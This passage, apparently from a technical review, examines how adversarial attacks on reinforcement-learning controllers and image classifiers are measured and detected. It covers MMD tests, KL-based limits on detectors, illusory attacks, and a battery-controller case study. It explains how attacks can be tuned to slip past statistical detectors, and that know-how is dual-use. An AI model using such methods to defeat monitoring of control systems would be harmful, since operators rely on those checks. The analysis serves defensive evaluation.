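where $\text{MMD}^2$ is the true distance and $\kappa_{copy}$ is the average similarity between a reading and its own copy. If $n$ is 100 and $\kappa$ is 0.6, two clean samples average 0.008. With a $\kappa_{copy}$ of 0.99, the sampling term for the copies is only 0.0002. The attack can shift the distribution by a squared MMD of more than 0.007 and still appear closer to the clean data than another clean sample would.

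In the battery study, one attack had a lower MMD than any of the 100 pairs of clean halves that Broda-Milian and colleagues used as a baseline. This shows that the perturbations were small relative to the ordinary variation in the readings, but not that the two distributions were the same. The sets should also be equal in size, because the sampling term shrinks as $n$ grows.

A simple change to the estimate removes most of this problem. For samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues give a version that omits the similarity between the $i$th reading of one set and the $i$th reading of the other. If the readings are in matching order, this leaves out exactly the comparisons between originals and their own copies. The p-value calculation must also change. Instead of shuffling the whole pool, the experimenter can keep each pair together and randomly swap the original and the copy.

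Dependence over time causes the opposite error. Two clean weeks of hourly temperatures contain 168 readings each, but if one week was warm and the other cool, they provide little more information than two independent observations. A permutation test treats them as 336 independent readings and will probably report a difference. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that clean data from consecutive months, weeks or days often failed the test, as did clean data split into odd and even hours. The data passed only when each day's 24 hours were divided at random between the two sets. A defender cannot do this with current and historical readings, because they come from different days.

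Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, used a *wild bootstrap* to allow for dependence. Instead of shuffling the observations, it multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random numbers that are themselves related over time:

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The setting $l$ controls how quickly the relationship fades. With $l = 24$, multipliers 24 steps apart have a correlation of 0.37. Neighbouring observations get similar multipliers, so the bootstrap no longer treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

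When Gao and colleagues used two kinds of dependent image data, the ordinary test exceeded its intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the wild bootstrap brought the rate back to that level. This correction may matter more for controllers than for image classifiers, because even clean readings in a control loop depend on one another. However, it suits dependence that fades with time and does not correct for seasonal differences, such as those between January and July readings.

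### The dispute over detection

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. For the digits, they measured MMD and *energy distance*, a related measure that uses plain distances instead of a Gaussian kernel, and averaged the values over sets of 1,000 images.

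| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (training and test images) | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| JSMA attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Blurring | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 |

With the Gaussian kernel defined above, MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the table must use another scale. The table's values can be compared only with one another. Blurring the digits raised MMD more than any of the attacks did, so a large distance is not evidence of an attacker. Blurring and subsampling raised MMD but lowered the energy distance, so the choice of distance can reverse the conclusion.

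The decision-tree attack had a lower MMD than the clean baseline, but the difference is tiny and the table gives no measure of spread. Pairing of original images with their altered copies is probably not the reason, because Grosse and colleagues drew each set at random from 60,000 images, so such pairs were rare.

They then ran the test 200 times at each sample size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected equality. For the digits, detection required 10 images for an attack on a support vector machine, 50 for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. Even 500 were not enough for the decision-tree attack. The FGSM result used an epsilon of 0.275, almost nine times the 8/255 common in tests on images, so the attack was easy to detect.

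A controller also needs time to collect samples this large. A battery controller takes just over two days to collect fifty hourly readings, and the attacked CartPole episodes described earlier ended within about 12 steps, too soon to collect fifty observations.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with the targeted form of their CW attack, without adapting it to evade the test. Clean images passed, but so did sets of 100 attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the test did not detect the attack even with 10,000 images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues later acknowledged in a footnote that attacks of this kind could defeat their approach.

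The 10,000 images were the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Carlini and Wagner do not say whether the clean set contained the same images. If it did, every attacked image had its original in the clean set, which would have made a rejection less likely. Gao and colleagues also found that the Gaussian-kernel test missed attacks on CIFAR-10, using sets of 500 images, and the possible pairing does not explain their result.

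Gao and colleagues attributed the failure to a Gaussian kernel that treats all pixel differences alike, a kernel width not tuned for detection, and dependence within the attacked data. Their evidence for dependence is modest. A standard measure of it rose by 13 to 14 per cent between clean images and the most strongly perturbed ones, and they reported no measure of spread.

The replacement test, SAMMD, compares images partly through the values in a late layer of the classifier, because an attack that changes the label has to change values inside the network, however little it changes the pixels. SAMMD tunes its kernel on part of the suspicious data by maximizing the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, then runs the test on the rest. In a comparison of tests on six attacks with an epsilon of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest detection rate.

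The images in this reply may have changed more than those Carlini and Wagner used. In another experiment in their paper, their attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.169, while an epsilon of 8/255 permits a distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The better kernel still clearly improved detection, because SAMMD detected attacks that the old test missed at the same epsilon.

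Gao and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the test. The ordinary attack fooled the classifier every time, compared with 89 per cent of the time for an attack aimed only at lowering the test statistic and 61 per cent for one aimed at both the statistic and the classifier. SAMMD detected all three attacks.

Oddly, the attack fooled the classifier less often when that was one of its goals than when it was not, which suggests that the combined attack was poorly tuned. Carlini and Wagner had warned that an obvious choice of objective often makes a defence look stronger than it is. The attackers also had to target a version of the test with fixed settings, because SAMMD adjusts its kernel to each new batch.

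The two sets of results are compatible because Carlini and Wagner showed that a particular test missed a strong attack, while Gao and colleagues showed that a modified test could detect attacks the old one missed. A high p-value from an untuned Gaussian kernel is therefore weak evidence that an attack on a controller is stealthy. SAMMD could use a policy's late layers as it uses a classifier's, but Gao and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

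Later work on classifiers still uses MMD, but in different ways. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a defence that tunes the kernel for detection, then trains a denoiser to reduce the MMD between clean and attacked images while keeping the labels correct. *USAD* (2026) treats detection as a test on a whole set of queries and stresses that success depends on choosing a statistic that captures the difference.

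### Wasserstein distance and KL divergence

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that readings have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For {0, 1} and {0.2, 1.2} it is 0.2. This is in the same units as the readings, so it is easier to interpret than the squared MMD of 0.020. The Wasserstein distance also keeps growing with the shift. It is 10 when both readings move by 10, and 20 when they move by 20. The squared MMD is 1.61 in both cases, because at a kernel width of 1 the original and shifted sets have almost no similarity. Like MMD, the Wasserstein distance is zero for the swapped temperatures.

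The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the probabilities of each value under the two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is infinite if a value occurs under $p$ but never under $q$, as when $p$ covers the values {0, 1} and $q$ covers {0.2, 1.2}. An experimenter therefore has to group the readings into bins or fit smooth distributions first, and the result depends on the bins or distributions chosen. If each observation has 31 readings and each reading has ten bins, there are $10^{31}$ combinations of bins to fill with data. The divergence also changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped, so experimenters have to state in any table of results which distribution came first.

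Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can be computed without estimating the probabilities. Gretton and colleagues tested it on samples of 250 observations with up to 2,500 dimensions, where such estimates would be meaningless. In high dimensions, one version of MMD detected a difference in means better than any rival test.

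## Evidence from detectors and from the order of readings

A distance between two sets of readings does not depend on the order in which the readings arrived. Suppose the true readings in four successive hours are 10, 11, 12 and 13, and an attacker changes them to 11, 10, 13 and 12. The two sets are the same, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is zero. But the true readings rise by 1 every hour, while the altered ones fall by 1, rise by 3 and then fall by 1.

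Comparing pairs of consecutive readings recovers some of this information. The true series contains the pairs (10, 11), (11, 12) and (12, 13), and the altered series contains (11, 10), (10, 13) and (13, 12). With a kernel width of 1, the biased estimate of the squared MMD between the two sets of pairs is 0.47. Longer windows would capture slower patterns, but each extra step adds dimensions, so the test needs more data.

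Many detectors have the same weakness. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the leading methods failed when disturbances depended on one another over time. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue in *DEEDEE* that a few simple statistics are often enough. Their detector uses only an episode's mean and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests, it was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors and used about 600 times less computation. But the attack in the example swaps readings, which leaves the mean unchanged, so only the similarity could reveal it.

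### Divergence between whole sequences

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses the KL divergence $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ to measure how detectable an attack is, where $P$ is the distribution of whole-episode sequences of observations and actions in clean runs, and $Q$ is their distribution under attack. (The paper calls its limit on this divergence $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to the largest perturbation.) The divergence depends on how likely each reading is given everything that came before it. For example, a reading of 10 may be ordinary in general but very unlikely straight after 11.

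A one-step task illustrates the measure. It has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the controller's expected return is 1 without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the return to 0, but also swaps how often the two states appear, which gives a KL divergence of 0.23. The most harmful attack that leaves these frequencies unchanged has a divergence of zero and lowers the return to 1/6, so it leaves no statistical trace but does a sixth less damage.

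A sequence can be plausible even if the perturbation is not smooth. In *CIVA*, Wang and colleagues report the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next. In the walking task, this was 0.65 for their own attack, 10.97 for the attack by Franzmeyer and colleagues, 19.97 for PA-AD and zero for a fixed pattern. Only an experimenter with the true frames can calculate this average, and a low value can mislead. In the example with four readings, adding 1 to every reading gives an average of zero and preserves the differences between successive readings, but makes the whole series too high.

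### A limit on every detector

However a detector works, it flags some sequences and passes the rest. Let $\alpha$ be its false-alarm rate and $\beta$ its miss rate, so that it flags a share $\alpha$ of clean sequences and $1-\beta$ of attacked ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of sequences, so $1-\beta-\alpha$ cannot exceed it. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation itself:

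$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - D_{TV}(P,Q) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.02, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A detector with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can therefore find at most 13 per cent of attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a sharper inequality for such cases:

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

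It lowers the maximum from 13 to about 8 per cent. They also write that both error rates are one half when the divergence is zero, but the rates only have to add up to one. A detector that flags 3 per cent of clean episodes will then also flag 3 per cent of attacked episodes, so its error rates are 3 and 97 per cent.

The limit weakens as data accumulate, because the divergences of independent readings add up. If each reading contributes 0.02, 100 readings have a divergence of 2, the square root equals 1, and the guarantee vanishes, but detection is still not certain. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution and the attack shifts their mean by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of exactly 0.02 per reading. The error rates of the best possible test add up to 0.92 with one reading and 0.32 with 100, for example 16 per cent false alarms and 16 per cent misses.

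Real readings depend on one another, but the divergence between whole episodes accounts for this. Divergence adds up across independent episodes, so a defender may detect an attack over several months even if it was almost impossible to detect in a single day.

The inequality implies that a detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is a lower bound on the total variation. A large difference therefore shows that the attack is detectable, but if the difference is small, another detector might still find the attack.

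### Tests with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their controllers a detector that learns to predict the next observation and accumulates its errors over the episode. They tuned it to flag about 3 per cent of clean episodes. The table gives the share of episodes flagged and the mean return, over five seeds with 200 episodes each. SA-RL is the learned attack described earlier. One illusory attack learned to approximately limit the divergence, and the other has zero divergence by construction.

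| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory attack | Zero-divergence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −761 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

SA-RL and the learned illusory attack had the same L2 limit of 0.2 per step, so perturbation size does not explain the difference in detection. Better-concealed attacks did less damage on Hopper, where regret fell from about 1,720 under SA-RL to 1,220 under the learned illusory attack and 280 under the zero-divergence attack. But in CartPole, all three attacks ended the episode almost at once.

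On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1 per cent of clean episodes but none of those under the learned attack. If the attacked sequences looked just like clean ones, it would have flagged about 3 per cent of them too. The zero rate means that they differ from clean sequences, perhaps by being more predictable, and a detector that also flagged unusually low errors might catch them.

The learned attack's low detection rates are also weaker evidence than they look. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the attack's limit on divergence according to how sensitive this detector was in each task, so another detector might have found it. The zero-divergence attack does not depend on such tuning, and no test on the same sequences could detect it better than chance.

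An attack can also be easy to detect and do little harm. In CartPole, an attack with an L2 limit of 0.05 set off the detector in 87 per cent of episodes, but the controller scored 485 out of 500.

Franzmeyer and colleagues adjust for detection by counting the damage as zero in every flagged episode. This assumes that the alarm comes early enough to prevent the damage. An attacked CartPole episode lasts about ten steps, and an alarm on the last step would be too late to keep the pole from falling.

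They also showed ten graduate students short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and asked whether each system was the same as the one in an introductory clip. The students marked 81 per cent of the SA-RL videos as different, 32 per cent of the illusory ones and 34 per cent of the clean ones. Because they marked clean videos as different about as often as illusory ones, the 32 per cent doesn't show that they noticed the illusory attack.

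The study is too small to show that people cannot detect the attack. The published percentages fit answers from nine people rather than ten, which means 108 judgements of illusory videos and 108 of clean ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the true difference between the two could be from −14 to +11 percentage points. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

### Detection rates for single states

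He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce an attack, AAT, whose perturbations take earlier ones into account. They gave two detectors 1,000 altered states from each attack. EPS-AD compares states with natural ones by a form of MMD, and layer regression (LR) looks for inconsistent changes across the layers of a neural network. These are the shares of altered Pong states that each detector flagged:

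| Attack | EPS-AD | LR |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83% | 77% |
| Skip | 74% | 54% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 34% |
| AAT | 45% | 35% |

AAT was harder to detect than FGSM, but no harder than AdvRL-GAN. The detector EPS-AD flagged Skip more often than it flagged PA-AD, while the detector LR did the opposite. Detection also varied by game, with EPS-AD flagging 43 per cent of AdvRL-GAN's states in Pong and 65 per cent in Seaquest. A ranking of attacks by how hard they are to detect therefore holds only for the detectors and tasks tested.

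The table does not give the detector's false-alarm rate, so the 45 per cent detection rate cannot be judged on its own. A detector that flagged 45 per cent of all states at random would have the same score, but if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the attack is easy to find. If the detector's errors were independent, it would miss ten altered states in a row only 0.25 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because successive frames resemble one another, but a modest detection rate per state can still make detection within an episode nearly certain.

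### F1 scores and the share of attacked data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, tested a detector that predicts each agent's actions and flags abnormal ones. Such a detector can react to an attack whose altered readings look normal. They report the *F1 score*,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacked cases the detector flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacked cases it missed. The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds nothing.

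Across eight environments, detection F1 scores were between 0.36 and 0.71 for the attack that alters one agent's readings at a time, and between 0.82 and 0.92 for random perturbations of every agent. The random perturbations were also two to three times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking fewer agents.

F1 includes false alarms, but it also depends on how much of the data the attacker altered. Take a detector that finds half of all attacked cases and flags 10 per cent of clean ones:

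| Attacked cases in 1,000 | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5 | 99 | 0.09 |

The second score makes the attack look far stealthier, although neither the attack nor the detector has changed. A detector with no skill can also look good, because flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the cases are attacked.

This may explain part of the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results. Their attack had its two lowest scores, 0.36 and 0.39, in the StarCraft battles with the largest teams. If each agent's action counts as one case, attacking one of 27 agents alters at most 3.7 per cent of cases. The other attacks on selected agents also had their lowest scores in these two battles, while the attack on every agent had some of its highest scores there. Publishing the false-alarm and miss rates separately would show whether this explanation is correct.

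### False alarms in use

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detector on a controller that takes hourly readings would raise about 88 false alarms a year, because it checks 8,760 readings. If an attacker alters the readings on one day of the year and the detector flags half of them, the operator gets 12 genuine alarms and 87 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight is real. For a controller that receives 60 frames per second, the same rate would produce 36 false alarms a minute.

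Rates per reading and per episode are not interchangeable. If a detector flags 1 per cent of clean readings independently, it raises at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of clean 100-step episodes. Requiring several flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, and short tasks leave little time for that delay. Wu and colleagues note that detectors based on sequences of actions may have high false-alarm rates on short tasks because they have too few actions to judge.

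*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports false alarms and detection delay for eight detectors and nine kinds of fault in a lunar-landing simulator. It compares scores after a fault begins with scores from fault-free runs at the same time steps. A lander close to the ground has different readings from one that has just started, so without this matching a detector could score well by telling late steps from early ones.

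Several detectors identified altered observations accurately, but delayed observations were still hard to detect. Delayed readings are genuine and in the right order, and only their timing relative to the controller's actions is wrong. For example, a battery's charge reading might start to rise an hour after charging begins. These tests used faults rather than attacks, so they do not show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to avoid detection.

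### Checking against a trusted sensor

The limit on detection applies to detectors that receive only the altered data. A separate measurement that the attacker cannot change may reveal an attack even when the altered readings have a KL divergence of zero. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses a robot's joint sensors for this. The sensors show where the arm must be in the camera image, and the detector compares that position with the one indicated by the model's visual features. Adversarial patches in the camera's view make the two positions differ.

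The tested patches reduced the undefended OpenVLA model's success rate to between 0 and 10 per cent. The reported average detection rates are 97.8 per cent with 1.7 per cent false alarms, and 93.8 per cent with 0.9 per cent false alarms. If those rates apply to single images, a robot that processes five images a second would have a false alarm about every 12 seconds at the 1.7 per cent rate. Two attacks adapted to the detector did less harm than the originals. The detector depends on accurate camera calibration and on joint readings that the attacker cannot alter.

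## One battery controller measured in every way

Most studies apply only one or two measures to a task of their own, so when two measures disagree across studies, the difference in tasks may be the reason. Broda-Milian and colleagues applied nearly all of the measures to controllers for the same battery. Their paper draws on Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), which gives the action errors and detection results in more detail.

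### A simulated house with a battery

The battery belongs to a house in CityLearn, a simulator for training controllers that store energy in buildings. The simulator reads each building's hourly energy needs from a file (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020, *CityLearn*). The controller only decides when to store energy, so a bad decision can't leave the house cold. Broda-Milian used a later version with recorded data from homes in California.

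Each step lasts one hour and each episode lasts one year, so the controller makes 8,760 decisions per episode. It receives 31 readings: 6 encode the time, 17 describe current and forecast weather, and 8 concern the building, including the battery's charge, the household load and the electricity price. Its action is a number from −1 to 1. An action of 0.25 charges the battery by a quarter of its capacity, and an action of −0.10 discharges it by a tenth. Charging a full battery or discharging an empty one has no effect, so an attack can change the action without changing what the battery does.

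The cost indicators divide the result with the controller by the result for the same house without a battery. Lower is better, and 1 means that the controller achieves nothing. The main indicator is electricity consumption:

$$\frac{\sum_h \max(0, E_h)\ \text{with the battery}}{\sum_h \max(0, E_h)\ \text{without it}}$$

where $E_h$ is the electricity the house takes from the grid in hour $h$, minus any it sends back. The *daily peak* indicator uses the average of each day's highest hour, and *ramping* adds up the changes in $E_h$ from one hour to the next. Adversarial regret is the increase in an indicator under attack.

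The consumption indicator does not subtract electricity sent back to the grid. Suppose a house needs 1 kWh in each of two hours. Without a battery, it takes 2 kWh from the grid. If a battery charges 2 kWh in the first hour and discharges 2 kWh in the second, the house takes 3 kWh and then sends back 1 kWh. The indicator is 1.5, although the house used no more electricity overall, ignoring battery losses.

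### The three controllers

The first controller, trained with the PPO algorithm, chooses among 20 charging and discharging levels. The second, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), can choose any value in the range. Both trained for 500 episodes and performed almost equally well without an attack. A third controller used PPO with continuous actions, to separate the effects of the algorithm and the action type. It tended to learn not to use the battery, and needed 80 times as many episodes and a different reward to reach a similar consumption.

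Without an attack, the discrete PPO controller's consumption was 0.88 and its daily peak was 0.89. Its ramping was 1.09, which is worse than with no battery.

### Changing almost every action

Broda-Milian first attacked the discrete controller with two methods from image classification, ACG and BB. ACG keeps its change to the input within a fixed limit, epsilon, which was at most 0.07 here. BB has no epsilon and searches for the smallest change that alters the action.

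| Attack on discrete PPO | Success rate | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| ACG, untargeted | 99% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| BB, untargeted | 100% | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| BB, targeted | 100% | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

ACG changed 99 per cent of the actions but raised consumption by only 0.03. The controller's benefit is the gap between 0.88 and 1, so the attack removed a quarter of it. Both untargeted attacks, ACG and BB, moved the action by two or three levels on average. ACG made the battery discharge when it should have charged, or the reverse, in only 6.4 per cent of hours, and BB did so in 7.5 per cent.

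Choosing when to attack did not help. Broda-Milian perturbed only the half of the observations to which the controller assigned the highest expected return, and compared this with perturbing a random half. The timed attack had a success rate of 98.8 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent for the random one, and did no more damage. Broda-Milian concludes that the task has no critical moments, unlike Pong, where one wrong move can lose a point. That is plausible for a battery, but the test is weak evidence for it, because a high expected return does not show that the choice of action in that hour makes a large difference, which is what an attacker needs.

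For the targeted attack, Broda-Milian trained a second controller to earn as little reward as possible and used its choices as targets. It alternated between heavy charging and discharging, and consumption rose to 3.27. Much of this may be electricity that went into the battery and back out to the grid. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues write that a battery in the original simulator has no limit tied to the building's demand. If the later version works the same way, the consumption indicator counts every charge and ignores every export. The ramping figure of 17.46 fits this explanation. Such swings would still be a serious problem for a grid operator if they happened in many houses at once.

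The targeted attack also needed far larger perturbations. The largest change to any reading averaged 0.29 of that reading's range and reached 0.8 in the worst hour, while the average for untargeted BB was 0.027. Temperature readings were wrong by several degrees. The thesis interprets 0.29 to mean that each reading moved by about a third of its range, but the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change. With the same targets, ACG succeeded only about a quarter of the time and had a negligible effect on the indicators.

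### Reversing the decision

The decision-reversing attack mentioned earlier lies between these two extremes. It succeeds if it causes any action in the opposite direction, so if the controller would have charged, any level of discharging counts. The table compares it with an ordinary PGD attack at the same epsilon of 0.05. The action errors (MAE) come from the thesis.

| Controller | PGD attack | Action MAE | Decisions reversed | Consumption | Daily peak |
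|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Ordinary | 0.583 | 27.4% | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| SAC | Reversing | 0.957 | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Discrete PPO | Ordinary | 0.126 | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Discrete PPO | Reversing | 0.226 | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 |

Another table in the thesis gives the last MAE as 0.266, so one of the two is presumably a typing error.

The SAC controller did worse under either attack than having no battery. If its clean consumption was about 0.88, like the discrete controller's, the reversing attack caused about 2.6 times as much regret as the ordinary one. The share of reversed decisions was 3.5 times as high under the reversing attack, while the MAE was only 1.6 times as high.

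Success rate ranks the attacks on the discrete controller in the wrong order. The reversing PGD attack changed 63 per cent of its actions and raised consumption by 0.08, while ACG changed 99 per cent and raised it by 0.03. Action MAE doesn't explain the difference. The 20 levels are about 0.1 apart, so ACG's shift of two or three levels gives an MAE of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Most reversing attacks on this controller had an MAE no larger than that. The reversing attack did more harm because it reversed four times as many decisions.

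But an analyst needs to know the size of the changes as well as the share of decisions reversed. A reversing version of ACG reversed 92 per cent of the SAC controller's decisions, almost as many as reversing PGD, but did less damage. Its MAE was only 0.568 because many of the reversed actions were close to zero and moved hardly any energy. The ordinary PGD attack had nearly the same MAE, 0.583, although it reversed only 27 per cent of decisions.

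Even together, the two measures do not capture the order of the actions. Another version of the attack tries to make the battery charge in one hour and discharge in the next. If the controller's own decisions do not alternate this way, a perfectly successful attack reverses only about half of them. At the larger budgets, this alternating attack still did more damage to the SAC controller than the ordinary reversing attack, because a battery that regularly discharges can keep taking power from the grid, while one that is always commanded to charge soon fills up.

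### Three noise ratios from one experiment

Broda-Milian compared random noise with a black-box attack on the discrete controller. The attacker trains a network to imitate the controller from a record of its observations and actions, then designs perturbations against the imitation.

At the same epsilon, the attack changed roughly twice as many actions as noise did, so the effect ratio was about 2. Noise needed almost ten times the epsilon to reach the same success rate, which gives a budget ratio of nearly 10. Measured by regret, the budget ratio is at least 4 and could be much higher, because the attack raised consumption by about 0.03 at an epsilon of 0.05, while noise caused no significant regret at any epsilon up to 0.2.

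Noise can change many actions without doing much harm because its effects on the battery's charge largely cancel out from hour to hour. The 20 action levels also limit the harm, since a small disturbance either leaves the action unchanged or moves it to a neighbouring level. A continuous controller might be more sensitive to noise.

The budget needed to cancel the controller's benefit, which happens when consumption reaches 1, is itself a useful measure. The reversing form of the black-box attack needed an epsilon of about 0.13 against the discrete PPO controller, 0.06 against SAC and 0.05 against the continuous PPO controller. (The paper gives both 0.13 and 0.05 for the discrete controller, but the second figure must belong to the continuous one.) A real attacker may need a larger epsilon. The imitation was trained on the full year of data, and the simulator repeats almost the same year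 in every episode, so the attacker had in effect already seen the coming weather.

### Making the readings plausible

An epsilon of 0.05 allowed some unrealistic readings because the simulator scales two of the features badly. Scaled solar output should run from 0 to 1 but never exceeds 0.004. In physical units, an epsilon of 0.03 lets an attacker change the temperature by 0.8 °C and the solar output by 26.4 kWh in one hour, although the panels never produce more than about 3.5 kWh.

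Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed a constrained version of the reversing PGD attack. It has an epsilon of 0.03 for most readings, leaves the time and the solar output alone, and changes net consumption by at most 0.00048. It also keeps every reading between 0 and 1, which rules out negative sunshine. This last rule alone reduced the regret by more than a third. These are the regrets that remained:

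| Regret under the constrained attack | Discrete PPO | Continuous PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peak | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

Measured by consumption, the discrete controller lost about a fifth of its benefit, while the other two lost most of theirs. The paper concludes that discrete actions make a controller more robust, and recommends them because they do not reduce clean performance. The consumption and daily peak results support this conclusion, but the ramping results do not, since SAC had the smallest regret on that measure. The two PPO controllers also differed in reward and training length, so the action type may not explain the whole gap between 0.025 and 0.104.

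The thesis states that the constrained attack never pushed consumption, cost or daily peak above 1, which is also hard to reconcile with the SAC result for daily peaks. If the daily peak under attack was at most 1, a regret of 0.273 means the clean value was below 0.73, far better than the discrete controller's 0.89.

### Would a statistical test find the attack?

Broda-Milian compared the altered observations with the true ones from the same year, using a Gaussian-kernel MMD test with 10,000 bootstrap samples. The baseline is the 100 pairs of clean sets mentioned earlier, each made by randomly splitting the 24 hours of every day. An attack passes if its MMD is no higher than the clean pairs' MMDs and its p-value falls within the range of their p-values.

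| Controller and attack | MMD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete PPO, ACG | 0.00015 | 1.0 |
| Discrete PPO, BB | 0.00060 | 0 |
| Discrete PPO, BB, battery charge excluded | 0.00010 | 1.0 |
| SAC, reversing PGD, epsilon 0.05 | 0.00054 | 0.00001 |
| SAC, reversing PGD, epsilon 0.03, time unchanged | 0.00017 | 1.0 |
| SAC, constrained attack | 0.00023 | 0.39 |

With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the smallest non-zero p-value is 0.0001, so the printed 0.00001 must come from a longer run or a slip.

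The two untargeted attacks show that the average size of a perturbation can be a poor guide to whether it is detected. BB's changes were about half as large as ACG's on average, 0.027 against 0.052, yet the test detected BB and missed ACG. BB made a few very large changes to the battery's charge reading, and excluding that reading raised BB's p-value from 0 to 1. Some of ACG's readings lay outside the range from 0 to 1, which a one-line check would have caught.

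The same problem appears on the SAC controller. The attack that could report 26 kWh of impossible solar output had a lower MMD than the constrained attack, which did not change the solar reading. The kernel uses scaled readings, so a change of 0.03 in solar output counts the same as one in temperature. A low MMD therefore does not mean that the readings are physically plausible.

The paper describes the constrained attack's observations as statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The MMD between the altered readings and the originals was lower than that of every clean pair, but this comparison favours the attack because each altered reading is paired with its original and because the sets differ in size. The altered readings cover a full year of 8,760 hours, while each clean set covers 4,380.

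The p-value shows the effect of the attack more clearly. A set compared with an exact copy of itself has an MMD of 0 and a p-value of 1. The constrained attack's p-value was 0.39, lower than the p-values of about four-fifths of the clean pairs. So the attack shifted the distribution by roughly as much as two independent samples of that size would differ by chance. The paired version of the test would probably have detected the shift.

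Some of the p-values are also hard to explain. On the discrete controller, one attack has an MMD of 0.00060 and a p-value of 0, while another has an MMD of 0.00078 and a p-value of 0.98. The thesis remarks that MMD and p-value are not directly correlated, but with a fixed kernel and equal sample sizes, a larger MMD should rarely be less significant. Either the kernel width changed between tests or one of the entries is wrong.

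### Changes from one hour to the next

The test clearly detected the same attack when Broda-Milian compared changes between consecutive hours instead of the readings themselves, with an MMD of 0.0035 and a p-value of 0. This is stronger evidence than the attack's earlier pass, because pairing makes a difference harder to detect.

The attack computes each hour's perturbation separately. It might add 0.8 °C to the temperature at two o'clock and subtract 0.8 °C at three, so that a steady afternoon appears to cool by 1.6 °C. On average, the absolute hourly change in temperature was 49 per cent larger than in the true data. The increase was 50 per cent for net consumption but only 7 per cent for the battery's charge. The attack was visible only in these absolute changes, because positive and negative changes cancel out in the signed average, which stayed almost the same.

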